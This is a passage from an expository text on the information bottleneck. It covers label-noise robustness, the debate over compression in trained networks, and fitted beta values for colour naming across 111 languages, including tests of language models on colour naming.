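Wrong labels make the gap between the sample and the distribution more serious. Huang, Sun and colleagues trained a variational bottleneck on CIFAR-10 images after corrupting half the labels evenly across classes (*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, 2025). At beta = 100 its final accuracy was 10.0 per cent, which is chance, while an ordinary network reached 79.4 per cent.

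Huang and colleagues blame the objective, arguing that a summary that is informative about noisy labels will also store the noise. For this kind of noise, that is true only of the sample. If the corruption depends only on the true class, the pixels don't show which labels were corrupted, and by the Markov condition T can't either. The true class is still the minimal sufficient statistic. Ten classes with half the labels wrong form a Hamming channel, where learning should begin by a beta of about 5, far below 100. The collapse must therefore come from the bounds, the training or the finite sample, where each picture has one label and a network can memorise the wrong ones.

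People's labelling mistakes, by contrast, depend on the picture. If most annotators mistake a blurred cat for a dog, even the exact bottleneck would keep the features that make it look like a dog. Huang and colleagues' remedy, LaT-IB, uses two encoders, one for the clean label and one for the noise. After a warm-up, it trains the first on examples whose labels are probably right and the second on examples whose labels are probably wrong, then trains both on the full objective.

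They tested it on CIFAR-10N, which has real annotators' labels, and compared it with a pipeline that first cleans the labels with a method called ProMix. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Labels combined from several annotators | Worst labels | Worst labels, with altered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational bottleneck | 86.11 | 73.80 | 36.56 |
| ProMix, then variational bottleneck | 92.35 | 91.24 | 36.05 |
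| LaT-IB | 94.17 | 87.95 | 54.18 |

Huang and colleagues argue from a theorem that cleaning labels first is suboptimal, but on the worst labels that approach beat their own method, LaT-IB, by more than three points. LaT-IB's clearest advantage is against altered images, and in that test the attack affected both stages of the ProMix pipeline.

### Does ordinary training compress?

Training an ordinary classifier minimises only the prediction term, with no penalty on I(X;T). In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that such training compresses the hidden layers anyway. Their claim is about how networks learn, so it could be true or false regardless of how good an objective the bottleneck is.

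Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main experiment used 12 binary inputs, with 4,096 possible patterns, and a binary label. They trained 50 small networks from random starts. To estimate I(X;T), they divided each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals and counted how often each combination occurred. The layers gained information about the label for a few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input for thousands more. They attributed this second phase to the randomness of gradient descent on small batches, and believed it largely explained why deep networks do not overfit. They also found that the trained layers lay close to the bottleneck curve.

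These networks add no noise. If X is continuous, a neuron's exact output can therefore hold unlimited detail about it, and I(X;T) is infinite. If X is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, almost any choice of weights gives each pattern its own output, so I(X;T) stays at 12 bits throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that narrower intervals push the estimate towards this constant. The falling curves therefore measured how many outputs landed in the same interval, that is, how tightly the network clustered its inputs.

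In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), a reply first published in 2018, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues traced the compression to the neurons' response function. The original networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow, nearly all outputs fall in the two outermost intervals, and the information estimate for a single neuron drops to about 1 bit. With ReLU, which has no upper limit, they found no compression phase. Tanh networks showed the same compression when trained on all the data at once, without random batches, so batch noise was not the cause. They also found that some networks generalised without compressing and others compressed without generalising.

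Goldfeld and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, which makes I(X;T) finite and so makes it meaningful to ask whether a network compresses its input. Some of these networks compressed their inputs as the representations of inputs from the same class clustered. When a constraint on the weights stopped the clustering, the compression almost vanished, and test accuracy was 98 per cent, compared with 97 without the constraint. For one small network, their theorem required four billion samples to guarantee a modestly accurate estimate of I(X;T). They used four million instead, after checking that the estimates were stable.

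ReLU networks behave less uniformly than Saxe and colleagues' result suggested. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the same ReLU network compressed from some random starts but not others, so an average over 50 starts showed neither phase clearly. These networks were also deterministic, so the result still depends on the choice of intervals. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) states more generally that a finite value of I(X;T) usually requires an added choice, such as intervals or noise.

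Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided this choice by using neurons that output only 0 or 1, so that I(X;T) equals the entropy of the layer's output. Sample size still limits the estimate, which cannot exceed log N bits for N samples. With 10,000 images, they trust it only for layers of up to about ten neurons. They trained 375 networks on four datasets, and most lost at least a quarter of their peak information about the input by the end of training.

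This compression was not reliably associated with better accuracy. Across different strengths of weight decay, a standard method against overfitting, the rank correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy ranged from −0.76 for one design on MNIST to +0.86 for another on images of clothing. A positive value means that the more compressed networks tended to be less accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger explain that I(X;T) falls whether a layer drops irrelevant detail or information it needs for the label. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) likewise describes the causal link between compression and generalisation as doubtful.

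The question is still open for networks of practical size. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one estimator designed for image networks did not scale to the widths of standard models such as VGG and ResNet. Nothnagel and Geiger know of no estimator that gives reliable values for contemporary networks on common datasets.

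## Colour words in human languages: estimating beta from behaviour

Researchers who study language have to estimate beta from an encoder that already exists, the way people name things, whereas someone who trains a network on photographs chooses beta and gets an encoder. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues estimated beta for the colour words of 111 languages. They wanted to explain why some languages have three main colour terms while English has eleven, and why unrelated languages often have similar categories.

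### Naming as a bottleneck

A speaker names a colour, and a listener tries to work out which colour the speaker meant. The input X is the speaker's intended meaning. Because perception is imprecise, this meaning is a probability distribution over colours, centred on the one the speaker saw. The word is T, and the target Y, which the listener must recover, is a colour drawn from that distribution. The encoder p(t|x) describes how the speaker chooses words for meanings. Zaslavsky and colleagues call I(X;T) the complexity of a naming system and I(T;Y) its accuracy.

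*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), a companion paper by the same four researchers, states the Markov condition for this model. The word depends only on the speaker's meaning, so it cannot carry information about which colour within the blur is the true one. A meaning here contains only colour, so the coloured object cannot affect the word either. This may be too simple, since *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that AI models that take images as input give identical colours different names on different objects. If people do this too, X has to include the object.

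### From naming data to a beta

The World Color Survey asked native speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies to name 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added English data for the same chips. They took p(t|x) to be the share of a language's speakers who used word t for chip x.

Each chip is a point in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space where the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. Each meaning is a Gaussian centred on its chip with a standard deviation of 8 units, a distance at which people can easily tell two colours apart.

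The model also needs p(x), how often people have to talk about each colour, but nobody has good data on this. For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find the distribution over chips that makes the words most informative about the chips. They then averaged these distributions across languages. The averaged distribution has an entropy of 7.41 bits, compared with 8.36 bits if all chips were equally likely.

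The bottleneck curve was computed by reverse annealing through 1,500 values of beta, with 330 words allowed. Annealing can miss the global optimum, so the true curve may lie above the computed one, and the languages may be further from it than they appear.

For each language, the fitted beta is the one at which its Lagrangian is closest to the optimal value. The gap at that beta equals the horizontal distance from the language's point to the curve, which is how much less complex the language could be at the same accuracy. The fitted beta is therefore one over the slope of the curve at the language's level of accuracy. Zaslavsky and colleagues divide this smallest gap by the fitted beta to get a measure they call efficiency loss.

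Some of their results are below. The last column shows how much each language differs from the optimal system at the same beta, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated).

| Language | Main colour terms | Fitted beta | Efficiency loss, bits | Difference from optimal system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacouba (Ivory Coast) | 3 | 1.017 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Iwam (Papua New Guinea) | 5 | 1.018 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Wobé (Ivory Coast) | 3 | 1.023 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
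| Culina (Peru, Brazil) | 4 | 1.024 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Dyimini (Ivory Coast) | 6 | 1.038 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Chavacano (Philippines) | 10 | 1.069 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| English | 11 | 1.085 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Of all the languages, Yacouba has the lowest beta and English the highest. In a cross-validated test that estimated p(x) without the language being tested, the average beta was 1.03 and the average efficiency loss was 0.18 bits. A language with more colour words does not always have a higher beta. Iwam has more main terms than Wobé, but its beta is lower because its words carry less information about colour.

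### What a beta of 1.03 means

Zaslavsky and colleagues conclude that colour naming across languages gives accuracy only slightly more weight than simplicity. The languages' betas also place them on the steepest part of the curve, where one more bit of complexity adds almost one bit of accuracy.

A range from 1.017 to 1.085 looks too narrow to separate three colour terms from eleven. But apart from a constant, the Lagrangian equals waste plus (beta − 1) times loss, so the relevant numbers are 0.017 and 0.085. By this measure, losing a bit of information about the colour matters five times as much in English as in Yacouba. The one-dimensional Gaussian formula gives a sense of scale. If Y is X plus noise, it becomes

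beta − 1 = (variance of the noise / variance of X) · 2^(2R),

where R is the information in T about X. A fivefold increase in beta − 1 adds 1.16 bits to T, enough to distinguish more than twice as many categories along one dimension, and colour has three.

For the same reason, the critical values of beta at which new categories appear are close together, just above 1. In the optimal systems, a green category has just appeared at Culina's beta, and a blue one appears at a slightly higher value. For beta between about 1.026 and 1.033, the model predicts that speakers will disagree about what to call blue things, and several languages in that range, including Aguacatec and Berik, show this pattern. The model does worse at low values of beta, where it predicts that yellow separates first, followed by black, white and red, while the simplest systems in the survey have black, white and red but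 no dominant yellow.

The formula also makes beta hard to interpret as a preference, because beta − 1 depends on the noise as well as on how much detail people express. Zaslavsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with a noise variance of 500, a value from earlier studies, instead of 64. The average beta rose from 1.03 to 1.77 with the same naming data. The efficiency loss rose only from 0.18 to 0.26 bits, so languages were still close to the curve, but the finding that they barely favour accuracy no longer held. Comparing languages under the same noise assumption is safer than interpreting any single value of beta.

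The fitted beta also describes a community rather than an individual speaker. Pooling speakers who place colour boundaries differently blends their encoders, which can only lower accuracy relative to the speakers' average. A typical individual would therefore tend to have a higher beta than the language as a whole.

### Is it hard to be near the curve?

A naming system's small distance from the information bottleneck curve is evidence of efficiency only if other plausible systems lie further away. The fitted beta alone is not evidence, because every system gets one, however inefficient it is.

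Zaslavsky and colleagues checked this with two sets of artificial systems. For the first, they shifted each language's categories around the colour circle, which preserves the number and rough shape of the categories but moves their boundaries to different hues. 93 per cent of the languages were more efficient than all 39 of their shifted variants, and the rest were more efficient than most of theirs. This is good evidence that a language's efficiency depends on where its category boundaries fall.

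For the second set, they generated 1,800 systems with 3 to 20 categories, each category a random Gaussian blob in colour space. The average efficiency loss was 0.33 bits for these systems and 0.18 for real languages, so even random systems of compact categories get fairly close to the curve. English, at 0.42 bits, does worse than the average random system. The comparison is rough because the random systems vary in complexity, but it shows that calling some languages "near-optimal" is a modest claim.

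### The choice of prior

The distribution p(x) comes from the same naming data that the model is supposed to explain, so the argument could be circular. Zaslavsky and colleagues point to the cross-validation in response. They add that their method picks the distribution under which each language is as complex as possible, while the bottleneck favours low complexity. Neither reply fully answers the objection. The languages left out of each round still share many features with the others, so an average over the rest already contains information about them.

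A stronger reply is to try priors that don't use naming data. One treats all chips as equally likely. For another, Edward Gibson and colleagues assumed that people talk mostly about objects, and estimated how often each colour appears in the objects in photographs compared with the backgrounds.

| Prior | Efficiency loss, bits | Difference from optimal system | Average beta | Beta for English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
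| Estimated from naming | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.03 | 1.085 |
| All chips equal | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.06 | 1.131 |
| Colours of objects | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 1.137 |

Languages stay close to the curve under all three priors. But the optimal systems resemble the real ones much less under the two independent priors, where the difference score roughly doubles. The claim that the bottleneck predicts the categories themselves therefore depends heavily on a prior that nobody has measured directly. Zaslavsky and colleagues doubt the object-based prior because it gives black and white very little weight. Their reply to Gibson's group, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), argues that the shape of colour space and what people need to talk about both play a role.

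### Rival accounts of efficient naming

The idea that colour categories are efficient is older than the bottleneck model. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* describes well-formedness, an earlier measure by Regier and colleagues that is high when a system groups similar colours together and separates dissimilar ones. Regier, Kemp and Kay later proposed a trade-off like the bottleneck's, but measured complexity by the number of main colour terms.

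If complexity is measured by the number of colour terms, making boundaries vague doesn't reduce it, so the best systems have sharp boundaries. The bottleneck predicts soft boundaries at any finite beta, and real speakers disagree about borderline colours. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the two accounts using the same prior and perceptual model. The bottleneck's predictions were much closer to the full pattern of speakers' answers, with a difference score of 0.18, compared with 0.47 for counting terms.

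If we keep only the most popular word for each chip, the bottleneck's advantage disappears, with a score of 0.31 against 0.32 for the rival. With equally likely chips, the rival does slightly better, scoring 0.50 against the bottleneck's 0.56. The case for the bottleneck over a simple count of words therefore depends on how it handles disagreement in naming. Some of that disagreement may come from speakers who each have fairly sharp boundaries but place them differently, and the pooled data cannot distinguish this from vagueness within a single speaker.

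### Efficient without being optimised for it

If languages are unusually close to the curve, pressure to minimise the Lagrangian may not have been what brought them there. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it had seen. Even with generic training methods, the networks developed systems with much the same balance of accuracy and complexity as human languages. The result depended on the networks using discrete symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues infer that efficiency is a general property of discrete communication and needs no specifically human constraint.

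Learning may also bring colour-naming systems close to the bottleneck curve. In a 2013 experiment by Xu and colleagues, each person learned made-up colour words from a few examples and then named all 330 chips. Their answers supplied the examples for the next person, and so on for 13 generations. The 20 chains started from random systems and became more regular, and a later analysis found that they ended near the curve.

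*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) simulated iterated learning and communication with neural networks and found that the two together produced efficient, human-like systems more clearly than either did alone. Explanations of this kind are compatible with the bottleneck as a description of colour naming, but they propose a different cause. A learner who prefers simple categories and a speaker who wants to be understood can together reach the bottleneck's optimal curve without either of them trading bits at a rate of beta.

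### Tests on language models

Language models offer another test, because nobody trains them on the bottleneck objective. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), Imel and Zaslavsky gave 39 models the 330 chips one at a time, mostly as red, green and blue values, and asked them to choose among 14 English colour terms. Many models produced simpler naming systems than English speakers do, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the English system. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better, though Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did not match English well.

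A model could pass this test by repeating colour information from its training data. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore ran the 2013 experiment on four of the models, using made-up words and describing the chips only as things with "features". Each chain began with a random assignment of 2 to 14 words to the chips. The model received a sample of labelled chips, 84 of them in the 14-word condition, and then labelled all 330. The next sample came from its answers.

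All four models moved towards the curve, and most of the improvement came within about four generations. The final systems in Gemini's chains covered roughly the same range of complexity as human languages, while those in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen chains were at the simple end. Shifting the final categories around the colour circle made Gemini's systems significantly less efficient, but the results for the other three models were less conclusive.

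Imel and Zaslavsky interpret this as a bias towards efficiency that goes beyond imitation. That is plausible for Gemini, but the made-up words don't rule out imitation. A model can recognise three numbers as a colour code without being told, and its training data contain much human writing about colours. Two of their other results are consistent with some imitation. The best models named colours much less like English speakers when given CIELAB coordinates, which are rarer in ordinary text but closer to human perception. Gemini also had trouble when Imel and Zaslavsky used pairs of numbers to describe 64 circles that differed in size and in the angle of a spoke, so they used pictures instead. With pictures, it developed compact categories in the four chains shown, though they did not measure the categories' efficiency on the bottleneck curve.

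Gemini's chains also became more efficient than the human ones, which is a problem for the claim that efficiency explains how people name colours. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found a similar gap outside colour when it used a bottleneck-style measure to compare the internal representations of more than 40 language models with human judgements about everyday categories. The models compressed more efficiently than people but missed finer distinctions of meaning that people make. A naming system closer to the curve is therefore not necessarily more like a human one, and people may be keeping information that the chosen Y leaves out.
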